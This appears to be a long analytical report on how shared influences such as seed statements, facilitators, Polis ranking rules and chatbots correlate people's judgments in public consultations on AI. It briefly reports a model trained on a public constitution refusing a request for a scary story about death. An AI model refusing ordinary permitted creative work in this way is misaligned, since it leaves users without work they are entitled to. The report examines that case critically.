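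The same report compares three years of Meta forums. In all ten national samples, from nine countries, more participants thought AI had a positive impact on their lives after the event than before. The gains ranged from 1.1 percentage points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. These results are weaker evidence than ten independent studies would be, because all the forums had the same sponsor, method and university partner. The report also gives no control figures alongside these results. Participants may have become more positive because they learned about uses of AI they hadn't considered, but spending a weekend discussing how to make a technology work well may also make almost anyone warmer towards it.

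### Snohomish County's 35 recommendations

Published accounts disagree on how many people sat in the Snohomish assembly. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports that 40 residents started work on the weekend of 2 May, and New America also gives 40. Sanford (2026), the journalist who covered it, counts 29 in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*. The vote on replacing staff with AI, which narrowly failed with 79% in favour, gives some support to the lower figure for the final votes. With 40 people voting, 31 in favour would be 77.5% and 32 would be 80%, so no result rounds to 79%, but 23 out of 29 does. If 11 people dropped out, the final votes exclude their views, and people who disagreed with the group may have been more likely to leave.

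The assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations with at least 80% support. Because the vote was anonymous, fear of how others would react is unlikely to be the only cause of these large majorities. But no published account mentions a private questionnaire at the start, so it is impossible to tell from the vote whether the members already agreed when they arrived or came to agree during the assembly.

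Members could also use the sticky notes on the draft proposals to drop or soften unpopular ideas before the vote. The pass rate therefore covers proposals that members had already adapted to the group's views, and is weak evidence of how far they agreed on AI in general.

Correlation between members' votes makes it easier for a moderately popular proposal to clear such a high threshold. If 70% of residents would back a rule after the same three weekends, and 29 members vote independently, the chance that at least 24 of them vote yes, as an 80% threshold requires, is about 9%. But the likelihood of a yes may vary from one assembly to another, depending on who speaks up or which expert comes. If it varies enough to give a correlation of 0.1 between members' votes, the chance rises to about 29%. Correlation also makes a rule that nearly everyone would back more likely to fail.

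Some of the shared influences are easy to identify. Before they drafted anything, members acted out the 911 call with the unhelpful automated operator. One member, Hillary Moralez, later told KNKX that "pretty much everybody hates AI calls". The assembly went on to pass its disclosure rule for the county's AI communications. Members had all just watched the same system fail, although most may have already disliked automated calls for years. The account of the exercise doesn't mention a scene in which an automated system helped somebody, for example by translating for a caller who spoke no English.

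Facilitators also shaped the agenda. Jessica Rhodes, who came to the assembly strongly opposed to AI, complained that they were "very dismissive" when members raised the environmental impact of data centres. The organiser replied that the assembly had a specific question to answer for the council. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators agreed to append them to the final report. Someone who read only the 35 approved recommendations could wrongly conclude that members had no interest in these proposals, when the remit had kept them out of the main discussion.

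According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, FIDE North America, which works on citizens' assemblies, was due to both advise on the design of the process and evaluate it. It would therefore partly be judging its own advice.

Members' later comments suggest several kinds of influence at once. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who had come to help the county get the most out of AI, said that talking to the others had made him consider its social effects. Moralez had hoped to stop the county from using AI altogether but came to appreciate its value for services such as translation, which sounds like persuasion. She also said that stopping everything was "completely not an option", but she could have accepted that and still wanted a complete stop just as much. Her votes for safeguards on the county's AI would look the same in the final count whether she had changed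 her mind about the technology or had settled for the best outcome she thought she could get.

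## Statement voting and large surveys on AI

People who vote on statements online don't share a room, so they can't follow the first speaker. But they all read the same opening statements, and the organiser decides which of the statements they submit to keep. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, ran the exercise behind *Collective Constitutional AI* with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. The exercise is useful for studying how much these two influences matter because the team published the votes, the code and an unusually frank list of its own decisions.

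### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. Participants also had to say they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this screen, people submitted spam and off-topic statements. The researchers assumed the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by then. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much easier test, so the participants represent Americans who were already following AI.

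The web page asked them to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They could agree, disagree or pass on each statement. The team had modified Polis so that people had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if fewer existed, before they could write their own. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34 per person, which matches the number of votes per submitted statement instead.)

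The 30-vote rule helped reduce duplicates and nonsense. It also meant that participants had to read other people's statements before writing their own. The first participants saw only the 21 seed statements and had to vote on all of them before adding any.

The Collective Intelligence Project then moderated the 1,127 submitted statements by itself, using criteria agreed with Anthropic. It removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks, and requests that training on written principles couldn't fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements. The researchers took the highest-scoring ones, merged those that overlapped, and reworded them as 75 instructions for training a model.

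In *Collective Constitutional AI*, the researchers removed duplicate statements to avoid giving an idea extra weight because several people had submitted it. This threw away useful evidence. If forty strangers each write that a chatbot should be honest, that is better evidence of separately held views than forty votes for one person's sentence. In Anthropic's blog post of the same name, the researchers concede that keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better, and say they aren't sure they made the right choice.

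Many statements still repeated each other after moderation. Before the final merging, the list had 13 about honesty and accuracy and ten about objectivity. Some participants may have been echoing a statement they had just voted on. Polis records who voted on what and when, so an analyst could count how many people wrote about honesty before the site had shown them a similar statement.

### Whether the seeds made a difference

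The researchers tried to include a variety of seed statements, some encouraging a behaviour and others forbidding one. They tagged eight as potentially controversial, including a pair that took opposite sides on individual liberty and the common good. Seven came from the constitution Anthropic had already written for Claude.

*Collective Constitutional AI* argues that the seed statements probably didn't affect the result much, because 275 statements remained after moderation and only the first few voters would have been more likely to see seeds. The team didn't test this, for example by giving a second sample different seeds.

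Later voters probably saw more seeds than this suggests. If all 275 statements had been available and equally likely to appear, someone who voted on 38 would still have seen about three seeds. If only 100 had been available, they would have seen about six in their first 30 statements. Voters would have kept seeing seeds, although most of the statements they read would soon have come from other participants.

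Nine of the 21 seeds appear almost word for word among the final 75 principles, some of them merged with participants' statements. Five of the nine came from Anthropic's constitution, including those against threatening or aggressive behaviour and against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty. None of the eight seeds that the researchers had tagged as controversial appear almost word for word. The nine are a modest share of the 75 principles, and the seeds as a group had no obvious advantage in the voting, since 43% of them were kept, compared with fewer than half of all statements.

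It is harder to tell what the seeds led other people to write. When the researchers ran pilots without seeds, participants were often confused and proposed out-of-scope statements, which suggests that the examples changed what people submitted. The examples may only have taught people the format. But the exercise began with a seed about racist and sexist remarks, and participants also submitted rules against encouraging racism and against racial discrimination. Many Americans would have thought of racism unprompted, and we can't tell from the anchoring experiments how many needed the reminder.

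The seeds also complicate one of the main findings, a roughly 50% overlap between the ideas in the public's constitution and those in the company's. The first example of this overlap in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* is a principle about human rights and protection against discrimination. That principle was a seed that the team had based on Claude's constitution. Participants' votes for it are evidence that they approved of it, but not that the public and the company arrived at the same idea separately. A count of the overlap that left out the seeds would be more informative.

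### How the score picks winners

To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers used group-aware consensus. Polis had sorted the voters into two opinion groups. For each statement, one estimates the chance that a random member of each group agrees, and multiplies the two:

group-aware consensus = chance of agreement in group A × chance of agreement in group B

The score is the chance that two people, one drawn at random from each group, would both agree with a statement. It is meant to stop a large group from outvoting a small one. A statement had to score at least about 0.723, which requires 85% agreement in each group if the two groups agree equally.

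| Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Score | Above 0.723? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 82% | 0.672 | No |
| 87% | 87% | 0.757 | Yes |
| 92% | 82% | 0.754 | Yes |
| 97% | 67% | 0.650 | No |

The first two rows could describe the same statement. Suppose 82% of each group would agree with it on its merits, but friendly wording raises agreement to 87%. The score then rises from 0.672 to 0.757, and the statement enters the constitution. Multiplying across groups doesn't prevent this, because both groups read the same wording. The software groups people by how they voted, not by what they had been exposed to, so agreement between people who usually vote differently may not be independent confirmation.

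The researchers set the cut-off by length, not by how much public support a rule ought to have. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and went down the public's list until they had 95 as well. They wanted the two documents to be comparable, and worried that training might fail on a constitution of a very different length. This method also means that if something had made people slightly keener on every statement, the cut-off would have risen too and the list would have stayed much the same. Only an influence that favours some statements over others can change which ones are included.

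Chance could also push a statement over the cutoff of 0.723. The 275 statements received at most 139 votes each on average. If those votes came equally from the two groups, a statement with a true score of 0.68 had about a one in five chance of passing the cutoff through sampling error alone. Half of all the statements scored above 0.70, so many were probably close enough to the cutoff for a few votes to decide whether they passed it.

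### What the platform contributes

The Anthropic exercise was a single conversation, which is not enough to tell which features of the result come from Polis. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) gathered the voting records of 119 Polis conversations, including government consultations and a German political movement's efforts to decide what it stood for. Of the statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author, 81.7% got more agree votes than disagree votes.

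Most statements on Polis win more agreement than disagreement, whatever the topic. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports low polarization and high consensus, and suggests that public participation in AI might transcend partisan divides. Showing that Americans agree unusually well about chatbots would require comparing these scores with scores on other topics.

Part of the explanation may be how Polis chooses the next statement to show. Gelauff worked out the rule from the source code. Let S be the number of votes a statement has received, and E a measure of how far it separates voters with different opinions. Then:

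a = (agree votes + 1) / (S + 2)

p = (pass votes + 1) / (S + 2)

priority = [(1 − p) × (E + 1) × a × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

The last factor gives more weight to new statements. It starts at 9, falls to 5 after five votes and approaches 1 as votes accumulate. The factor a gives more weight to statements that people agree with, and no factor does the same for statements they reject. If two statements have 20 votes each, no passes and the same E, one that 16 people agreed with is (17/9)², or about 3.6 times, as likely to come up next as one that eight agreed with. If they have ten votes each instead, one that everyone agreed with is 121 times as likely to come up next as one that everyone rejected.

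Passes reduce a statement's chance of appearing even more. If the first five voters all pass on a statement, it becomes 1,296 times less likely to appear than if all five had agreed, again with E held equal. Five people who pass because they didn't understand an awkward sentence can therefore nearly stop it from appearing.

These priorities mean that people writing their own statements have mostly read ones that others liked, but the priorities don't change how anyone votes on a statement once they see it. Gelauff can't say whether participants write agreeable statements because they feel pressed to match the ones they have seen. He points out that a software bug made Polis ignore these priorities between March 2025 and July 2026, so researchers could compare conversations from that period with others as a natural experiment. The Anthropic exercise took place while the rule favouring agreement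 was in force, though the team might have changed it in their modified version.

Gelauff's figures on seeding are more reassuring. Organisers wrote a median of 23 seeds, so Anthropic's 21 were typical. Of the opening seeds, 70.1% received majority agreement, compared with 84.2% of participants' own statements. If people deferred to the organiser, we would expect the opposite. But organisers often use seeds to introduce contested positions, as Anthropic's team did, and participants may prefer to write statements nobody could object to. We also can't tell from the comparison how much agreement either kind of statement would have received without the other.

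Moderation makes a conversation look more harmonious than the full set of submissions would. Gelauff compared rejected statements that had already collected at least ten votes with others in the same conversation. The rejected ones had 9.3 percentage points less agreement, mostly because more people had passed on them, and disagreement was not significantly higher. Moderators seem to have more often removed statements that bored or confused people than statements that offended a majority. They rejected a little under half of submitted statements across the 119 conversations, while the Collective Intelligence Project removed about three-quarters.

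Polis also automatically counts people as agreeing with the statements they write. Gelauff used people's other votes to predict how they would have voted on their own statements, and predicted disagreement for 18.5% of the statements he could score. The method is rough, and one automatic vote makes little difference among 139, but in a small conversation where a statement gets only ten votes, it accounts for ten percentage points.

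### Opinion groups that depend on their history

Polis can report between two and five opinion groups, so it reports at least two even if everyone holds much the same views. Of the 114 conversations with a reported number of groups, 85 had two, as Anthropic's did. Anthropic's result is therefore weak evidence about whether Americans form two camps on AI.

The published groups also depend on the order in which votes arrive and on when moderators remove statements. Voting takes place over days, and the software keeps updating a two-dimensional map of the voters and the groups on it, starting each update from the previous one. Two conversations could therefore end with identical votes but different groups. Organisers publish the votes and the final groups but not the intermediate steps, so nobody can reconstruct how the groups formed.

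Gelauff could not recover the reported groups from the exported data. When he recalculated only the number of groups, from scratch using the final votes, he got a different number in 42 of 112 conversations, usually a higher one. He doesn't claim that the new numbers are better. Repeated runs from different random starting points gave identical results 97.8% of the time, so the choice of starting point doesn't explain the differences.

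Group-aware consensus multiplies the agreement rates of all the groups, so the number of groups can change how statements rank. If 86% of group A and 85% of group B agree with a statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.85, or 0.731. If the software instead splits group B in two, with 95% agreement among two-thirds of its members and 65% among the rest, the score is 0.86 × 0.95 × 0.65, or 0.531. A second statement, with 84% support in every group under either division, scores 0.706 with two groups and 0.593 with three. The first statement therefore ranks higher with two groups, and the second ranks higher with three.

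Anthropic's team published its data and its grouping calculations, which is more than most Polis organisers release. Outsiders can redo the analysis with three or four groups and check how many of the 75 principles remain.

### What voters see of one another

The Polis voting card doesn't show a running tally of votes. According to Gelauff, it shows a single statement, three buttons and the number of statements remaining. Participants see a summary of the opinion groups after they respond. The paper on the Anthropic exercise describes a screen with instructions and a voting box, and mentions no display of results. A running tally beside each statement would make statement voting resemble the music experiment, where download counts made some songs far more popular than they would otherwise have been.

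People who read the summary and then keep voting know something about what others think, but neither paper reports how many did this. Only about 8.5% of Polis participants are known to return for a second session, although people who return on another device would look like new voters. So copying a majority is unlikely to be the problem for most votes.

Gelauff found that people take 10.1% longer to vote when they disagree with the majority. People who can't see the tally can only guess that they are in the minority, so they may be hesitating because the statement is harder to accept or reject from their point of view, rather than because of social pressure.

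Participants read dozens of opinions in other people's own words, and these statements can give them ideas or persuade them. This is a much weaker form of social influence than listening to a confident person across a table.

### What the participants agreed on

Some of the agreement in the Anthropic exercise looks real. The lowest-scoring statement got 0.04, so people weren't clicking "agree" on everything. They rejected statements that AI should have emotion and that it should be an ordained minister. The two seed statements about liberty and the common good failed because the opinion groups disagreed. So when both groups backed a rule against encouraging self-harm, and several participants wrote versions of it themselves, it is reasonable to believe that most participants wanted it.

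Other principles won because nobody could object to them. Under the final list, a model should choose the response with "the most good qualities", the one that is "most worthwhile" and the one that is "most acceptable". People with opposite views of what makes a good chatbot can vote for all three. In a typical Polis conversation, participants cast about 30 votes in four minutes, or one every eight seconds. In that time, a participant can approve of honesty but can't work out what it should mean when a dying patient asks about their chances.

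One of the 75 principles in the public's constitution favours the response that is "least scary". When asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on that constitution declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution told one. The voters may have wanted AI systems not to be frightening, without meaning to stop anyone from asking for a scary story. A single exchange can't prove that this principle caused the refusal, but the researchers present it as an example.

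The constitution also asks for answers that go along with the conversation "without filter" and for answers that don't help anyone break the law. Someone can sincerely support both principles, but they conflict when a user asks how to pick a lock. The researchers acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to implement it. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

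The consensus across the whole list also comes from how the researchers selected the statements. They ranked them by agreement and kept the top ones, so the constitution would have consisted of widely supported principles however divided the public was about everything else. This kind of ranking also favours vague statements, since making a rule more specific gives somebody a reason to vote against it. The disagreements are in the statements that were left out, so an organiser who wants to know what the public thinks should publish those just as prominently.

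### Rating concrete answers

One remedy for vagueness is to show people what a rule would do, as OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment survey did by having people rank actual chatbot answers. Someone who thinks honesty means bluntness will rank the answers differently from someone who thinks it means admitting doubt, so their rankings show a disagreement that would be missed if both were only asked whether AI should be honest.

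The survey introduced other shared influences. For example, if all four answers to a prompt begin with a warning to consult a doctor, ranking them cannot show that participants would prefer an answer without the warning. They could express that preference by writing their own criterion, but only if they thought of it.

Participants ranked the answers to each prompt before scoring the six supplied criteria, so the criteria couldn't affect their first ranking. They could affect later rankings, because by the second prompt participants had seen what the researchers thought might make an answer good. If the order of the prompts varied between people, an analyst could test for this by comparing how people ranked the answers to a prompt when they saw it first and when they saw it last.

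The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues fall between a survey and statement voting. In each round, about 1,000 people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI on Remesh, a platform that Anthropic's team considered as an alternative to Polis. Some questions have fixed options. For others, participants write an answer and then vote on a sample of other people's answers. Participants write their first open answer before reading anyone else's, so other people's answers can't influence it, but the answers they then read may influence what they write for the next question.

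All the participants in a round also get the same questions and background text in the same order, so similar answers from different countries may reflect this shared framing, as at the forum on AI agents. To measure the framing's effect, the organiser would need to give some participants a different wording or order.

Paid raters, whose judgments companies use to train models, have even more in common, because they get written instructions on what counts as a good answer. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, reports that its raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of it in the final evaluations. High agreement under either set of instructions would show that the raters understood them, but not that the public shares those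 priorities.

*Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar et al., 2023) provides some evidence that people copy patterns from instructions. It examined 14 datasets for testing language models in which paid workers had written the test questions. The examples in the instructions often followed recognisable patterns, which the workers reproduced in their questions. Polis participants reading seed statements are in a similar situation, although the workers were trying to satisfy an employer and had less reason to express their own views.

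Instructions also determine which differences a rating can detect. Anthropic's team had raters compare the model trained on the public's constitution with the one trained on the company's. The raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness, the company's usual standards, and found little difference. But the public's constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people, and a model could improve on both without being rated more helpful or more harmless. The researchers suggest tailoring each future evaluation to the constitution it tests.

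### Anthropic after 2023

In December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude users to talk to an AI interviewer about their hopes and fears for AI. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that the participants came from 159 countries and spoke 70 languages. They answered separately and in their own words, so they couldn't follow each other's answers. But they were all Claude users who had chosen to take part, and the same AI system interviewed them all. If its follow-up questions tended to steer people towards certain worries, this bias could have affected every interview, and the large sample would not average it out.

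Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks external reviewers. Anthropic has also held talks with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. According to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, the company hopes these talks will inform the constitution and the behaviours it tests for. Experts from different traditions may raise objections that no survey respondent would think of in eight seconds. But Anthropic chose whom to talk to, so agreement among these experts can't be taken as agreement among the public.

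None of these efforts involved a vote on principles, so they can't show whether the 75 principles from 2023 would be chosen again with different seed statements or a different sample of Americans.

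## Language models as an influence shared by many participants

Like the AI interviewer that questioned 81,000 Claude users, a chatbot can nudge people in the same direction even if they never meet. This can happen in an ordinary consultation if participants ask a chatbot about the issue, let it write their answers, or vote on a text it drafted. A single model's errors and leanings do not cancel out across participants, whereas much of the influence would if they took advice from different friends.

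Most people who use AI choose from a handful of services. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 American adults for the research group Epoch AI in March 2026. In the previous week, 31% had used ChatGPT, 21% Google's Gemini and 11% Microsoft's Copilot, and no other service exceeded 8%.

Suppose 1,000 people rate a proposal from 0 to 10, their own views have a standard deviation of 2.5, and each person has a 30% chance of consulting the same chatbot first. Some chatbots would raise their users' ratings and others would lower them, and the standard deviation of this shift across chatbots is one point. The probability that two given people both consult the chatbot is 0.3², or 0.09. Multiplying this by the variance of the shift, which is 1, gives a covariance of 0.09 between their ratings. Dividing the covariance by the variance of one rating, 6.55, gives a correlation of about 0.014. By the earlier formula,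 the 1,000 ratings then provide about as much information as 68 independent ones.

If the users were split evenly among three chatbots with unrelated leanings, the effective sample size would be about 180. Real chatbots probably share some leanings, because companies train them on much of the same text. The one-point shift is only an illustration.

### A machine that drafts the common ground

A model's influence is most direct when it writes the text that a group then endorses. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe such a system, which they built at Google DeepMind. They called it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. In total, 5,734 adults in the UK took part in the research, usually in groups of five, on questions such as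 whether to lower the voting age to 16. For each question:

1. Members privately write a short paragraph with their opinion, and usually their reasons.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predictions to select statements for the group.
3. Members rate and rank the selected statements, then privately criticise the winner.
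4. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, which members rank again.
5. Members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

A round takes about 15 minutes. The members never talk to each other, so they can't follow a confident first speaker, but they all read text written by the same algorithm, and they know that an algorithm wrote it.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received training and a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, though, and couldn't revise their statements after criticism.

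The researchers measured division by asking members for their positions before and after the session. If 80% of a group agree with a proposal and 20% disagree, the group's agreement score is 60 points. In three sets of groups with 1,692 participants, the score rose by about 8 points on average. In the first set, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

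Another 372 people rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement did not increase, so reading others' opinions doesn't by itself explain the convergence. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the AI may not be essential either.

### Agreeing with a text and agreeing with each other

Members' own positions moved closer together, so the machine did more than find wording they could all accept. Their approval of a statement is weaker evidence of agreement than this change, because the machine selects statements it predicts members will like, and a vague statement can please people who disagree. Ruth came to support having chatbots alert a relative when a user talks about suicide, and Martin privately still opposes it, but both could endorse "chatbots should take such talk seriously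 while respecting users' privacy".

After each round, participants said in 66.6% of cases that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original paragraph did, but in only 30.1% did they report having moved closer to the group. So in at least a third of cases, people preferred the group's text without thinking that they had moved towards the group. The machine-written statement may simply have been clearer than their own paragraph, or vague enough to cover their view.

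Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because they consider the process fair, even if they don't fully agree with it. The team returned to this question in an essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), where common ground means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they personally believe it. An organiser looking for terms that people can accept together could reasonably use a statement accepted in this way, but one who wants to record attitudes should use members' separate ratings.

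The essay also considers scaling the method up to a thousand residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would look for common ground at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. But if the same model drafted every statement, any leaning it had would affect all 100 tables, so agreement between tables would not be independent confirmation.

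The 2024 paper has some evidence on this risk. In April and May 2023, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population used the machine to discuss the same nine questions. On five of them, opinion tended to shift in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. This could be because good arguments came up in many groups, or because the model was slanted.

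The researchers tested for a slant by checking whether groups moved further towards a proposal when more of the machine's statements were more favourable to it than the members' middle opinion. The relationship was weak and not statistically significant (p = 0.15), which is some evidence against a slant that varied from group to group. The test would not detect a slant that was equally strong in every group. It also measures only how far statements are for or against a proposal, so it could miss a shared framing, such as treating prison mainly as a question of cost.

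### Advice from several AIs

People can also consult AI before they give an opinion, and they may treat agreement among several AIs as independent confirmation. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Participants predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Each participant made 50 predictions. After each prediction, they saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers and could change their answer. Every adviser was right exactly 70% of the time.

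With three advisers instead of one, participants' accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on income and from about 64% to 68% on dating. Five advisers were not significantly better than one. The next table covers panels of three, and shows how often people who had disagreed with the panel's majority switched to it, and how often they kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong:

| Prediction | Switched, panel unanimous | Switched, panel split 2–1 | Kept correct answer, panel unanimous | Kept correct answer, panel split 2–1 |
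|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

On these figures, if 1,000 people started with the right answer about someone's income and all consulted the same unanimous but mistaken panel, about 790 would switch to the wrong answer. They would make the same error even if they had never heard of each other.

As in Asch's experiment, one dissenter made a large difference. When one adviser in a panel of five dissented, switching fell from 67% to 38% on reoffending and from 65% to 42% on dating. The fall on income, from 88% to 74%, was not statistically significant.

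Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because unanimous panels were right more often than the participants. But people could easily have overestimated how much evidence the agreement provided, because the advisers were simple statistical models that had all learned from the same 500 cases. A language model, GPT-4o, only put their reasons into words. Tsuchiya and Baba also didn't assign agreement at random, so the cases on which advisers agreed may have differed in other ways.

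None of those predictions concerned values. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) asked 127 British and American participants one factual question and one value question. Each participant discussed both in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents and reported an opinion between −50 and +50 before the chat and after each of its four stages. For some participants, all three agents opposed their view throughout. For others, one agent opposed it and two supported it. For the rest, the agents started with the same split, but the two supporters switched sides one after the other during the second half of the chat.

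On the factual question, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all the agents opposed them. The difference from the gradual condition was about 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations, depending on the stage. On the value question, people changed their opinions about 7 points less, and the three conditions differed less consistently. Tsuchiya and Baba also cite an earlier study of social issues in which participants didn't treat agreement between AI agents as a sign of reliability.

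When chatbots all give the same advice, it may influence a consultation more through facts than through values. Someone deciding whether chatbots should alert relatives might ask several of them how often such alerts save lives. If the chatbots all give the same wrong figure, people with very different values could change their answers in the same direction.

Some of Lee and Lee's participants suspected that the agents were coordinating and became more committed to their original view. They were right to doubt that three agents running on the same model were independent. But a shared reaction against an AI would also correlate people's answers, so an organiser can't assume that suspicion makes those answers independent again.

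### Answers written with a chatbot

Participants sometimes use a chatbot to help answer a survey without telling the organiser. Zhang, Xu and Alvero report in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025) that 34% of people from a popular recruitment site said they had used one to help with open-ended questions.

The share of participants who use AI depends heavily on where the organiser recruits them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recorded when participants copied the questions or pasted in text, and asked them whether they had used AI. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site popular with academics, of using AI, and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They suspected nobody in a separate Prolific group that they had asked not to use AI, but each group had only 50 people,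 so the difference between the two Prolific groups could be chance.

Copying and pasting is an imperfect sign that a participant used a language model. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 45% of participants in a pilot on Prolific copied or pasted text. In the main study, which blocked pasting and added other safeguards, 4.7% tried to. Some of these participants may only have been looking up a word or moving their own writing from another program.

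Estimates of how often AI agents complete whole surveys by themselves vary more widely. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) found that 6% to 41% of participants across seven platforms failed tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. According to *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026), researchers at Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses across 12 platforms as AI, but about 16% on Mechanical Turk. Prolific sells access to human participants, so it has an interest in a low figure, but its test correctly classified all 125 AI-completed and 124 human-completed surveys in a trial described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

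When people get help from a chatbot, their answers become more alike. Xu and Malkin compared the meaning of answers on a scale where 1 is identical. Average similarity was 0.535 among suspected chatbot users and 0.347 among everyone else. Suspected users also mentioned a median of four themes, compared with one for the others. An organiser who counted themes could wrongly conclude that the public had many concerns and broadly agreed about them. People's real priorities might also be harder to see. Only 11.1% of the suspected answers asked drone operators to delete people's data, compared with 29.6% of the rest.

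Most of the suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, where about 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses. Some of the similarity may therefore come from people who coordinated or held several accounts. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing text from language models with answers people wrote for three studies before ChatGPT existed. The models' answers were still more alike than the people's, and more positive, particularly when they described social groups.

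In a consultation about AI, a participant who asks a chatbot whether chatbots should disclose that they are AI may submit the answer that its developer trained it to give. If the developer then uses the results to write its rules, it will be relying partly on its own earlier decisions.

### Simulated participants

An organiser could also skip recruitment and have a language model play the participants. The model might answer as a retired nurse in Ohio, then as a student in Texas, then as thousands of other invented people. But their answers would all share the model's errors, so adding more people would only give a more precise estimate of how the model answers.

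The invented people are also likely to be too similar to each other. Zhang and colleagues' comparison suggests this, and Rilla and colleagues note that text from models tends to follow the dominant patterns in their training data. Giving each simulated participant an age and gender doesn't solve the problem. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) did this with nine kinds of AI agent in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, but the agents' free-text answers about AI were still far from the average of 3,242 Americans. Their numerical ratings were much closer, so an organiser who checked only those could wrongly conclude that the simulation worked.

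Letting simulated participants talk to each other may narrow their opinions further. In a group task in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), language models moved towards their peers' choices more strongly than people did. When the majority's answer was worse than a model's own, this conformity could quickly eliminate the best answer in the group. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reviews an experiment that adapted Asch's method for eleven models. All of them conformed, although the larger ones conformed less.

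*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) measured how open simulated discussants were to the group's opinions and found an average of over 80%. If each member gave 80% weight to the group's average and 20% to their own first opinion until everyone's opinion settled, they would all end up a fifth as far from the average as they started. A standard deviation of 0.25 would then fall by 0.20, to 0.05. In the 21 deliberative polls that Luskin and his co-authors studied, the standard deviation within groups fell by only 0.013 on average. The comparison is rough because the questions and procedures were different, but an organiser who used such a simulation to predict a human assembly could greatly overestimate how much consensus it would reach.

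### Wider participation and room for dissent

Chatbots can also help people take part who otherwise wouldn't. Rilla and colleagues point out that some survey participants use them to translate instructions or improve their writing. Banning chatbots could exclude those people or make their answers shorter and less clear. The organiser usually can't distinguish them from participants who also let the chatbot choose their opinion. Accepting answers in any language and translating them afterwards would remove one reason to use a chatbot, although using the same translation model for everyone could introduce errors of its own.

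The Habermas Machine's revised statements also gave minority opinions more weight than the minority's share of the group. Tessler and colleagues estimated how much each side's opinions contributed to the group statements, using software that represents the meaning of a text as numbers. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the ones revised after members sent in criticisms. However, outside judges saw no significant difference between the machine's statements and those by human mediators in how well the statements included the minority view.

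Giving a minority more space in the text didn't stop members from drifting towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with disagreement, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Members may have drifted because the majority more often had the better argument, or because they took the statement as a sign of where the group was heading. They didn't move further towards the majority when they saw more statements leaning its way, which counts somewhat against the second explanation.

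AI agents can also supply dissent when a group has none. In Lee and Lee's experiment, people changed their opinions more slowly when only one agent disagreed with them. Some dismissed the two supportive agents as "yes-men" and found the dissenter more independent. An organiser could use such an agent to raise a drawback that the briefing left out. But if every table heard the same scripted objection, it would be another shared influence on participants' judgments, and the organiser would have chosen which objection they heard.

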